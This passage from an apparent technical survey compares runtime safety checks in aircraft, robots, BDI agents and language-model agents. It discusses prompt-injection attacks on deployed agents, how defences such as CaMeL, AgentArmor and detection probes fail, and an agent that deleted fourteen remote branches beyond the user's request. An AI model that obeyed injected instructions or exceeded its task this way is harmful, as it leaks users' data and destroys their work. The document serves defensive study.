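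Auto GCAS has a good record. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The saves are persuasive because investigators can see from the flight recording that the pilot was not responding. They don't provide a false positive rate, but the US military has kept extending the system. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

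### Shields before and after the choice

Auto GCAS overrides a pilot who already knows how to fly. A reinforcement learning program, by contrast, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try harmful actions unless something prevents it. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common approaches. Engineers can change what the learner optimises, or they can put a safety filter, often called a shield, around it during training.

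*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) generates the shield automatically from a simplified model of how the environment responds and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For every situation in the model, an algorithm works out which actions keep the rule satisfiable whatever the environment does next.

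Take a learner that operates the valve filling a 100-litre tank. (The numbers are for illustration.) Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and once opened it has to stay open for three seconds. At 95 litres the tank is not overflowing, but opening the valve could add 6 litres, so a shield has to rule that action out. It can do so in two places:

- A shield placed before the choice gives the learner a list of safe actions. At 95 litres the list contains only "keep closed", and the learner picks from it.
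- A shield placed after the choice lets the learner pick anything. If it picks "open", the shield replaces this with "keep closed" before the command reaches the valve.

Both prevent the overflow. Placing the shield first means that the learner never proposes an unsafe action, but the learner must handle a list of safe actions that changes at every step. Placing it afterwards works with almost any learner but complicates training. If the learner chooses to open the valve and the shield keeps it closed, the engineer must decide whether to assign the reward to the chosen action or the executed one, and whether to add a penalty. Without a penalty, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because the shield always corrects them. In either case, the shield normally has to stay in place after training.

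In agent harnesses, some hooks act before the model chooses an action, as Gemini CLI's tool filter does, and others act after it chooses but before the tool call runs. Filtering needs less judgement, but it removes a tool's harmless uses along with its harmful ones. Classifiers that veto tool calls act at the same point as a shield that checks actions after the controller chooses them, but they lack the model of the environment that gives a shield its guarantee.

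### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that can veto a robot's use of lethal force. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. The rest of the robot's software selects a behaviour in the usual way, but any behaviour that involves lethal force must pass through the governor before it reaches the actuators.

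The governor checks the proposed action against written prohibitions from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking certain sites, and written obligations from the mission's orders. It permits force only if the action violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for a combination of weapon and aim that keeps expected harm to civilians within limits, and withholds fire if it finds none.

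Sha's switch allows an unproven command by default, whereas the governor blocks any command without positive grounds to permit it. The difference suits their fallbacks, because an aircraft that blocked most of its pilot's commands would be unflyable, while a robot can hold fire at almost any time.

The governor's weakness is that it has to rely on the robot's own perception of who is a combatant and what building is in view, whereas Auto GCAS compares a trajectory with surveyed terrain. If that perception is wrong, the governor will misapply a correct rule. Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation, which can show that the constraint logic works but provides little evidence of whether sensors could supply the facts it needs on a battlefield.

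### Email and databases have no brakes

Each of these designs needs a model of the hazard and a safe action to fall back on. For many language model agents, one or both are missing.

| System | Model of the hazard | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Robot near a wall | Distance, speed, braking rate | Brake |
| F-16 | Terrain map, aircraft performance | Roll level and pull up |
| Tank valve | Water level, flow rates | Keep the valve closed |
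| Armed robot | Written rules, uncertain perception | Hold fire |
| Email agent | None in general, since harm depends on who reads what | Hold the message; nothing once it is sent |
| Database agent | Partial: rules on the form of the data, not on its truth | Undo before the change is final; afterwards only a backup, if there is one |

Agents have one advantage over robots because the harness can make a call wait. The *vt* term in the braking formula then drops to zero, so a slow monitor doesn't have to veto any earlier than a fast one. Holding the message is also usually a good enough fallback, unless it was urgent.

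A robot approaches danger gradually, so a monitor can measure its clear distance as it shrinks from five metres to three to two, and step in at 1.6. Agents pose a harder problem because a single call can take them from a fully recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. In the branch run, all fourteen branches were on the server before the delete command and none were there afterwards. The check has to catch that particular call, because there is no shrinking margin to measure beforehand.

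The switch also needs to predict what a command will do. Git's dry run shows which branches a command would delete, but not whether a colleague still needs one of them or whether the user meant to include remote branches. A terrain map contains all the information that matters for avoiding a hill, but there is no comparable map of what people want from their data.

Sha's sorting example applies to language model agents better than the aircraft examples do. It requires a quick way to check the answer and a slow method that already works. Both can be available when an agent rewrites a slow database query. A harness can run the old and new queries on copies of the data, compare the results, and keep the old query if they differ. Matching results on a few copies don't prove that the queries are equivalent, but an error in the new query can do no harm during the comparison.

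### Keeping the guarantee outside the language model

One way to address these difficulties is to leave the language model unverified and have a small component beneath it provide the guarantee. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this approach for physical systems such as vehicles, power grids and groups of robots. The language model acts as a supervisor, adjusting settings such as a target speed every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs the machine at millisecond rates. The model's outputs pass through a safety filter before they take effect, and if a call to the model times out, the last setting stays in force.

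Du and Chan treat a model's mistaken output as a disturbance of limited size. Suppose the ideal target speed is 2.0 m/s and the model sets 2.5. If the controller's command changes by at most *L* units for each 1 m/s change in the target speed, the command will be off by at most 0.5*L*. A controller that tolerates disturbances of this size will keep the machine close to where it should be. The bound on the machine's deviation grows with the model's error and with the time between calls to the model.

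Du and Chan call this result a design template rather than a theorem, and they identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The weak point is the assumption that large errors are rare enough to bound. That assumption is plausible for a number such as a speed, which engineers can clamp to a range, but it means little for a choice between two destinations when one is wrong.

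The safety filter is easier to justify, because the argument from the recoverable set holds for any commands, provided the language model cannot alter the filter. Du and Chan let the model adjust constraints. If it can reduce the minimum distance to a wall, engineers have to certify the model as part of the filter. The model must therefore be unable to change the hard limits, much as the lowest layer of Brooks's robot needed inputs that the layers above could not overwrite.

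Even a perfect filter of this kind protects only against the physical hazard. A hospital robot could deliver medicine to the wrong patient without coming within 1.6 metres of a wall. An email agent has no certified controller beneath it, because a mail server will deliver any properly formatted message.

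## What does the belief-desire-intention architecture say about when to check?

A monitor needs a record of which patient a hospital robot was supposed to visit to stop it from giving medicine to the wrong one. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents keep such records in separate data structures that other software can read. Their designers also had to decide how often an agent should review its commitments. Reviews take time, but an agent that never does them can keep following a plan that no longer makes sense.

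### Intentions close questions

The architecture grew out of a philosophical account of planning. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans that guide later reasoning as well as action. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for machines with limited computing power. In their example, an agent that has planned to attend a meeting no longer weighs whether to go. It works out how to get there on time and ignores options that would make it miss the meeting. The plan saves effort only if the agent usually doesn't reconsider whether to go.

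The design runs two quick tests before the agent deliberates, which takes more computation. A compatibility filter discards any new option that conflicts with the agent's existing plans. A filter override checks the same options for signs of an important problem or opportunity, and when it finds one, the agent reconsiders the plan that conflicts with that option. Bratman and colleagues accept that a practical filter may be "leaky", letting through options that do conflict, or "clogged", blocking options that don't, and monitors make the same two kinds of error.

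They illustrate the trade-off with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. In one version, Rosie arrives and finds that somebody has turned the contrast off. Turning it up is far cheaper than fitting a new tube, so reconsidering is worthwhile. In another, Rosie discovers that the old tube is repairable, compares repair with replacement and chooses repair. Repair is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the time spent comparing. In a third, Rosie ignores a spare tube lying nearby. That is a mistake only if the spare is better and comparing the two would have taken little time.

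No designer can avoid all of these errors. If a trigger fired only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the deliberation would be pointless, because the agent could simply adopt the new option. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that the trigger must take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on a single dimension that it can assess with almost no computation. A similar trigger for a coding agent might check whether a command deletes anything on a server. A few lines of code can often do this, and a slower monitor can handle the harder question of whether the deletion is sensible.

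### The interpreter cycle

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes two bad policies for an agent. One, from decision theory, is to recompute the best action whenever the world changes, which can take so long that the world changes again. The other, used by ordinary computer programs, is to run to the end regardless of changes. Storing intentions separately lets an agent follow a policy between these two, and the paper gives a loop for it. The paper doesn't discuss outside monitors, so the last column of the table is inferred from the data that exists at each step.

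| Step | What the interpreter does | Where a check could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Reads a queue of events and lists the plans that could respond to them | Remove forbidden plans from the list |
| Select intentions | Deliberates and stores the chosen plans as intentions | Compare the new commitment with the user's request |
| Execute | Carries out one action, if an intention calls for one now | Veto the action |
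| Take in events | Queues whatever happened during the cycle, so that beliefs can be brought up to date | Test whether the new information is plausible |
| Drop goals and intentions | Removes those that have succeeded and those that have become impossible | Confirm the success or failure independently |

The check on new intentions has no close counterpart in a language model agent. A BDI agent stores its commitment before it takes the first action, so a monitor can reject the commitment. In the branch run, a BDI agent would have had to adopt "delete the matching remote branches" as an intention first, and a monitor could have rejected that intention before the agent wrote any delete command.

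The last step depends on how firmly the agent holds its intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of agent and leave the choice to the designer. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent drops a commitment when a change in its beliefs warrants it, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change. OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, used single-minded commitment for its landing schedule. It kept a sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its assigned time. It did not reschedule when the wind changed if the aircraft could still arrive on time.

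A rule like this makes supervision easier because it lists in advance the conditions under which the agent will change its plan. It also shows what the agent will miss. For example, the OASIS scheduler would have kept a workable sequence even after the wind made a better one possible.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured how much the policy matters in a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear while it moves. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

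Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans usually stayed valid while cautious agents wasted time reviewing theirs. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they could abandon a hole that had vanished or turn to one that had just appeared. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to work. Later experiments in a richer version of Tileworld replicated and extended these results.

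The experiments support a general relationship between how fast the environment changes and how useful checking is, but they can't be used to set a checking interval for a coding agent. A Tileworld agent that chases a vanished hole loses only some time and points, while a coding agent can delete a colleague's work. The cautious agents were also reviewing their own plans for efficiency, whereas an oversight monitor may be looking for actions that the agent considers good.

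### How often to check: an illustration

A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose a check costs *c* and runs every *k* steps, so that checking costs *c*/*k* per step. Changes that invalidate the plan arrive at a rate of *r* per step, and each one costs *h* for every step that it goes unnoticed. A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, so it waits *k*/2 steps on average. The total cost per step is

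*C* = *c*/*k* + *rhk*/2.

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives *c*/*k*² = *rh*/2, so the best interval is

*k* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

With *c* = 1, *r* = 0.02 and *h* = 1, the best interval is 10 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of late discovery | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
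| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

At these settings, an agent that checks at every step does exactly as badly as one that checks every hundred steps. An agent whose interval is half or double the best one does only 25% worse, so a rough estimate of *r* is enough. Because of the square root, an agent should check twice as often when the world changes four times as fast.

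The model assumes that harm builds up gradually and stops once a check finds the problem. This fits an agent that has wandered off its task or is working from an outdated file. It doesn't fit the branch deletion, where the whole loss happened in a single call. Let *H* be the size of such a loss and *r* the share of steps that would cause one. A check every *k* steps lands just before the harmful call only one time in *k*, so even with a perfect monitor the cost per step becomes

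*C* = *c*/*k* + *rH*(1 − 1/*k*).

Under this formula, the best policy is either to check before every step, if *rH* is greater than *c*, or never to check, if it is smaller. Suppose one call in 1,000 would destroy something worth 5,000 checks. Then *rH* is 5 and *c* is 1, so the agent should face a check before every step.

The kind of trigger Bratman and colleagues describe, which takes little computation, improves on both checking every step and reviewing periodically. If only one step in 50 could delete anything, and simple code can reliably identify those steps, checking only those steps averages 0.02 checks per step instead of 1 and catches the same losses. Periodic review therefore suits gradual drift, but each irreversible action needs a hook before it.

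### Plans about plans

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early BDI system, let programmers write the policy for reconsidering as a set of plans. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes using it to control Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI. Each plan in PRS has a body, which lists subgoals, and an invocation condition, which describes when the plan is useful. In the paper's scenario, a robot on a space station is fetching a wrench for an astronaut when it notices a warning light for a faulty jet. The light activates a plan for malfunctions, and the robot deals with the fault, then returns to fetching the wrench.

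Some plans in PRS, called metalevel plans, operate on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. They can choose between several applicable plans, reorder or suspend intentions, or decide how to respond when a goal fails. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989) explain in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* that the interpreter has fast, fixed defaults for every decision, and that a metalevel plan overrides a default when its invocation condition is met. The programmer can make the agent deliberate more and behave cautiously rather than boldly by writing conditions that are met more often.

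Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to faults in the space shuttle's manoeuvring jets, using a simulator. When a request for a pressure reading arrived while PRS was investigating a suspect sensor, it finished investigating first and could tell the requester about the delay. By default, the interpreter tried each applicable plan once and, if they all failed, dropped the goal unless a metalevel plan found a reason to try again. Firby's reactive action packages kept retrying, which Georgeff and Ingrand criticise because the robot could loop forever.

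Deliberation of any length could make such a system slow to notice an emergency, so PRS allows interruptions after every primitive action, including the primitive actions inside metalevel plans. This puts a limit on the delay. Let *p* be the longest time a primitive action can take, *n* the greatest number of events per second and *t* the time needed to match one event against the plans. A cycle of length *D* brings in up to *nD* events, so *D* = *p* + *nDt*, which gives

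*D* = *p*/(1 − *nt*), provided that *nt* is less than 1.

For example, if each action takes one second, ten events arrive per second and each event takes 0.05 seconds to match, the agent notices every event within two seconds. This maximum delay grows in proportion to the longest action. If a coding agent's harness waits for a ten-minute test run to finish before checking for new events, a message from the user can go unread for ten minutes, however fast the monitor is.

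Metalevel plans are a good precedent for deciding when to check, but not for making the checker independent, because they run on the same interpreter as the plans they supervise. A stalled interpreter would stop both, as happened to Remote Agent's executive. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent might raise its own threshold for reconsidering when it notices that too much deliberation is fruitless. That is a sensible way to save effort, but the agent should not be able to change the threshold of a monitor that guards against its mistakes.

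### Verifying a fixed plan library

Programmers normally write a BDI agent's plans before it runs. The agent chooses among these plans and combines them but doesn't invent new ones, so a verifier has a limited set of behaviours to examine. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) formalises this by limiting a BDI agent's possible strategies to those that result from executing its predefined plans, given its goals and beliefs. Each plan is a rule that specifies a reasonable action for reaching a goal when some condition holds.

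One example is a game with three locations in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts at a depot at B, the gold is at C and an opponent is at A. If the agent has rules for moving, collecting and depositing, it can win by moving right, picking up the gold, moving left and dropping it. Without the rules for collecting, it can still reach the gold, but the opponent may win. A verifier can establish both facts from the rules, without running the agent.

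Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have applied similar reasoning to complete agent programs, notably in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They write the programs in Gwendolen, a BDI language, and check them with a model checker called AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF exhaustively checks the same code that the agent will later run. Because this happens beforehand, it doesn't slow the agent down. AJPF can check, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

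That property concerns a belief. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy it while in the wrong room, so the proof covers the agent's decisions but not the accuracy of its inputs, which needs a separate check. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes doing some of the verification at run time. The agent would query a probabilistic model of the consequences of its choices before making them.

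The guarantee also depends on the plan library staying the same. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues outline a Mars rover that replaces an action that keeps failing, for instance by finding another route around a blockage. They assume engineers must verify the agent again when its plans change, but hope to identify cases where this is unnecessary. Where learning from failure would be dangerous, as with drones, they consider a controlled stop safer than trying to recover.

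### Robots, BDI agents and language models compared

In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson finds three features that spread through both robotics and BDI design: modularity, a hierarchy for selecting actions, and a system that monitors the environment in parallel with the agent's main work. Bryson treats this convergence as strong evidence that the features are useful, but concedes that a useless feature can survive as part of a successful design. The convergence is still encouraging for oversight, because designers who wanted capable agents and had no particular interest in supervising them kept adding a separate monitor.

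| Stage | Layered robot | BDI agent | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor readings and a world model | Event queue and belief database | Messages, files and tool results in one text |
| Planning | Planner sends tasks to the executive | Interpreter selects plans from a library and stores them as intentions | Model writes reasoning, and sometimes a plan, during the run |
| Action | Command to a controller or module | Primitive action from the body of a plan | Tool call |
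| Self-evaluation | Executive waits for a success condition or a timeout | Interpreter drops achieved and impossible goals | Model makes another tool call or writes a final message |
| Reconsideration | A failure or timeout triggers repair or replanning | Commitment rule and metalevel plans | No fixed rule; the model can change course on any pass |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most entries in the last column are text that a model has read or written, with no separate structure behind them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that telling a classic knowledge-based system a new fact changes a stored record, which the system then uses to answer questions. A language model has no such record. A fact in its prompt can affect the current session, and retraining can change what the model has learned, but retraining is expensive. A monitor can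 search a BDI agent's belief database for a false entry, but with a language model it can search only the text, and the model may be relying on something it learned in training that isn't in the text.

Language model agents also lack a separate place for instructions. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defines how an agent written in AgentSpeak, another BDI language, processes messages from other agents. The agent's plan library and current circumstances determine whether and how it acts on a message, so a message can only have effects that the programmer's plans provide for. In a language model agent, the user's request and a sentence in a downloaded file both become part of the model's input. The harness can label them differently, but no interpreter enforces the labels, so the separation depends on the model following them.

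The verification methods also have no fixed set of plans to check, because a language model agent writes new plans in each run and can produce different ones for the same request. AJPF would have no plan library to examine in advance. Under the rule that Stringer and colleagues assume, engineers would have to verify the agent again every time it changed its plans.

Stated intentions are the least reliable part of the comparison between belief-desire-intention agents and language model agents. In PRS, an intention is the stack of plans that the interpreter executes, so reading it shows what the agent is set to do next. But if a language model writes "I will only delete local branches", nothing in the harness forces its next tool call to comply. Vieira and colleagues define exactly when an AgentSpeak agent intends something, but they point out there is no principled way to attribute such mental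 states to arbitrary software. A model's written plan may still be useful evidence about its next action, but experiments are needed to determine how useful.

### Putting the records back

Bădică and colleagues describe current language model agents as hybrids in which developers surround the model with explicit components for memory, planning and tool use. These components restore part of the BDI separation. A database outside the model can hold facts between sessions, and the harness can inspect or correct them. Some agents, such as Voyager, keep a library of reusable skills, which resembles a plan library. But an agent that adds its own skills changes which behaviours somebody would have to verify.

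For oversight, the harness can go further and store the user's goal and any approved plan in records that the model can't edit. In the branch run this would work as follows:

1. The model proposes a goal, "remove old local branches", and the user confirms it.
2. The harness stores the confirmed goal outside the model's text.
3. Before each tool call, a compatibility check compares the command with the stored goal. A command that lists branches passes.
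4. A command that deletes branches from the server conflicts with the goal, so the harness blocks it and asks the user whether to change the goal.

This is the filter of Bratman and colleagues, with the user controlling the override. The model still reads the goal as text, alongside everything else, and may misread or ignore it. The monitor has a separate, protected copy, so the check in step 3 works even if the model has lost track of the goal. The check can still fail if the goal is too vague to compare with a command, as "clean up old branches" was.

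Developers could recover more of the BDI guarantee by limiting the model to choosing among plans that programmers have already written and verified. The agent would then share the weakness Bădică and colleagues identify in classic rule-based systems, which fail on anything outside their rules. A bank that handles the same twelve kinds of request might accept that limit, but a developer who wants an agent to fix unfamiliar bugs could not.

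## What can a check on the agent's inputs catch?

A protected copy of the user's goal lets a monitor judge what the agent does, but the agent may already be working from bad information. A check on the inputs runs earlier, when the harness has received a tool result and the model hasn't read it yet. Three kinds of fault can arise around this point, and the branch run could have suffered from any of them:

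- **Hostile content:** an attacker hides an instruction in a commit message that appears in the branch listing.
- **Stale information:** a colleague pushes new work to a branch after the agent has listed it.
- **A misread result:** the listing is accurate and current, but the agent reads 3 April as 4 March and takes a recent branch for an old one.

Only hostile content is visible in the text when it arrives. The listing goes stale later, and the misreading happens inside the model, so detecting either requires more than the incoming text.

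### Detecting hostile content

An attacker could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data by sending one specially written email, even if the user never clicked on anything. A message in a public GitHub issue led another agent to publish data from its user's private repositories. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites both as demonstrations on deployed products.

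*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists three ways a gate on tool results can respond to suspicious text: blocking it, flagging it, or sanitising it by wrapping it in quotation marks or a similar structure. Anthropic chose flagging. A probe on its servers scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools. If it finds suspicious text, it adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The agent can still use the rest of the result, which matters if the page with the injection also contains documentation it needs. But the model under attack still decides how to act on the warning, so Anthropic backs it up with the action classifier, which never reads tool results.

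A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It adds little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. Kale and Vishwanath tested linear probes on six open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks with planted instructions. They suspected that the usual way of scoring such probes was too easy, and confirmed it with a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text. The baseline scored 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

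They then tested the probes on harmless cases that resembled the attacks, and retrained them with some of these cases as negative examples. The table gives the median share of these harmless cases that the probes flagged at their default threshold, in applications from the training data.

| What the agent has just read | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool result without the injection | 80% | 17% |
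| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| A real attack in plain text | 98% | 96% |

The retrained probe did less well in applications it was not trained on, flagging only 58% of plain-text attacks. Even in familiar applications, most of its alarms at this threshold would be false if 1% of tool results carried an attack. It would flag about 74,000 of every million results, and at most 10,000 of those could be attacks. A stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal results, removes most of these false alarms, and the retrained probe still caught a median 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who write their text to evade the probe.

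Some false alarms occur because the detector doesn't have the user's request. Text counts as an injection when it contains instructions to do something the user didn't request, so a detector needs both the text and the request to identify one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tests widely downloaded detectors, but leaves out two because they flagged every harmless excerpt from README files. It also tests giving a general language model both the user's request and the tool result, so that the model can compare them.

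### Fixing the flow before the agent reads

A different approach is to limit what untrusted text can influence, whatever it contains. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack:

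1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. It writes a Python program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the records in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no access to privileged tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
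4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the security policy before it makes each tool call.

An attacker who plants "email this data to me" among the records cannot add an email step to the program, which has none, but can still corrupt the summary. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which give the agent a different task, from attacks on data flow, which feed it false content for the right task. Fixing the program in advance stops control-flow attacks. The policy check in step 4 is there for data-flow attacks. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

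*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5 when policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed a much smaller share of its tasks.

CaMeL makes agents less capable even without policies, partly because the planning model has to write code that handles results it hasn't seen. In that setup, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its median token use is also higher, at about 2.8 times the input and 2.7 times the output of an undefended agent (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

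CaMeL may add little measured security to the strongest models. On a separate injection benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against an undefended Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The reason to use CaMeL with such models is therefore its guarantee against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

That guarantee covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues split the Slack task between three CaMeL agents, and the attack worked. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Their fix passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and it reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero.

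CaMeL would not have stopped the agent from deleting the fourteen branches, because the planning model could have written a program to delete old remote branches in response to the user's vague request, with no hostile text involved.

### Tracking the flow during the run

CaMeL has to commit to a program at the start, whereas AgentArmor lets the agent plan as it goes and reconstructs the flow of data at each step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, describe the process:

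1. AgentArmor intercepts each tool call that the agent proposes, before the tool runs.
2. A language model infers which earlier texts led to the choice of tool and to each of its arguments. For a meeting reminder, the choice of the email tool might come from the user's request and the address from a contacts file.
3. A registry labels the data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. A value that draws on several sources gets the trust level of the least trustworthy one.
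4. If untrusted data has influenced something that requires trusted data, or confidential data is about to leave its permitted circle, AgentArmor rejects the run.

AgentArmor therefore judges the agent's inputs at the action stage, when their influence has become visible. Wang and colleagues compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

| | No defence | CaMeL | AgentArmor |
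|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | 73% | 48% | 72% |
| Attacks that succeed | 41% | 0% | 3% |

AgentArmor keeps nearly all of the agent's usefulness but loses the guarantee, because step 2 depends on a language model that may attribute an action to the wrong text. The 72% also slightly overstates its usefulness, because the table counts only runs without attacks. When AgentArmor stops an attack, it rejects the run, so the user's task goes unfinished too.

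Both designs fail when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow its instructions precisely. AgentArmor can either allow such requests and miss injections in the file, or forbid them and block many harmless tasks. In two reruns without policy checks, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that carried out every instruction in the file, including the attacker's. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats these cases as a limit of information-flow defences in general, since four independent systems failed on them. The user has given the file authority over the agent, and a label that records where text came from can't distinguish the landlord's instructions from an attacker's.

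### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best recent results for the probe come from a test of the whole product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July, running each of 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen ten times. An injection succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

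None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also checks actions automatically, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 0.09% on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

We can't tell from the evaluation how much the probe contributed. Auto mode switches on the probe and the action classifier together, and Trajectory Labs tested Claude only with both or with neither. With neither, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded across three models, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so the safeguards had almost nothing to stop. With both, the success rate would have been zero even if the probe had detected nothing, as long as the classifier caught those two attacks or they happened to fail the second time. To measure each safeguard's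 contribution, testers would also need to run the probe alone and the classifier alone, using attacks that often beat the unprotected model.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%. In the worst case, the test amounts to 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

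Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to each target. Repeated attempts can succeed much more often than a single one. In Anthropic's figures for the even older Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results of the comparison with Codex.

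### Stale information is often harmless

Data can change after an agent reads it and before the agent acts on it. One precaution is to block any action based on data that has since changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how many safe actions this would block. They took sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and changed the data just before each one took effect. Only some of the changes made the action unsafe.

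In one example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. A guard that compares version numbers blocks the promotion if the record has gone from version 17 to 18. It does so whether the update was an auditor's note, which leaves the snapshot fit to promote, or a failed new validation, which makes promotion unsafe.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that it blocks | Actions completed safely |
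|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The version number of the record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition that the action depends on no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards let through an unsafe action that the declared conditions covered. Outdated information is often harmless because an action usually depends on only a few facts, and most changes affect other facts. For example, new commits on a branch make it unsafe to delete, but a new comment on an old pull request makes no difference. The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so they don't predict how often a guard would interfere on a real system.

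The guard that checks conditions can catch only the hazards its list covers. It let through all five hazards that the list left out, such as deleting a file that a new job had just started to use. The version guard caught three of the five because the changes behind them happened to alter the record. For an irreversible action, a designer who isn't sure the list is complete may reasonably accept the version guard's false alarms.

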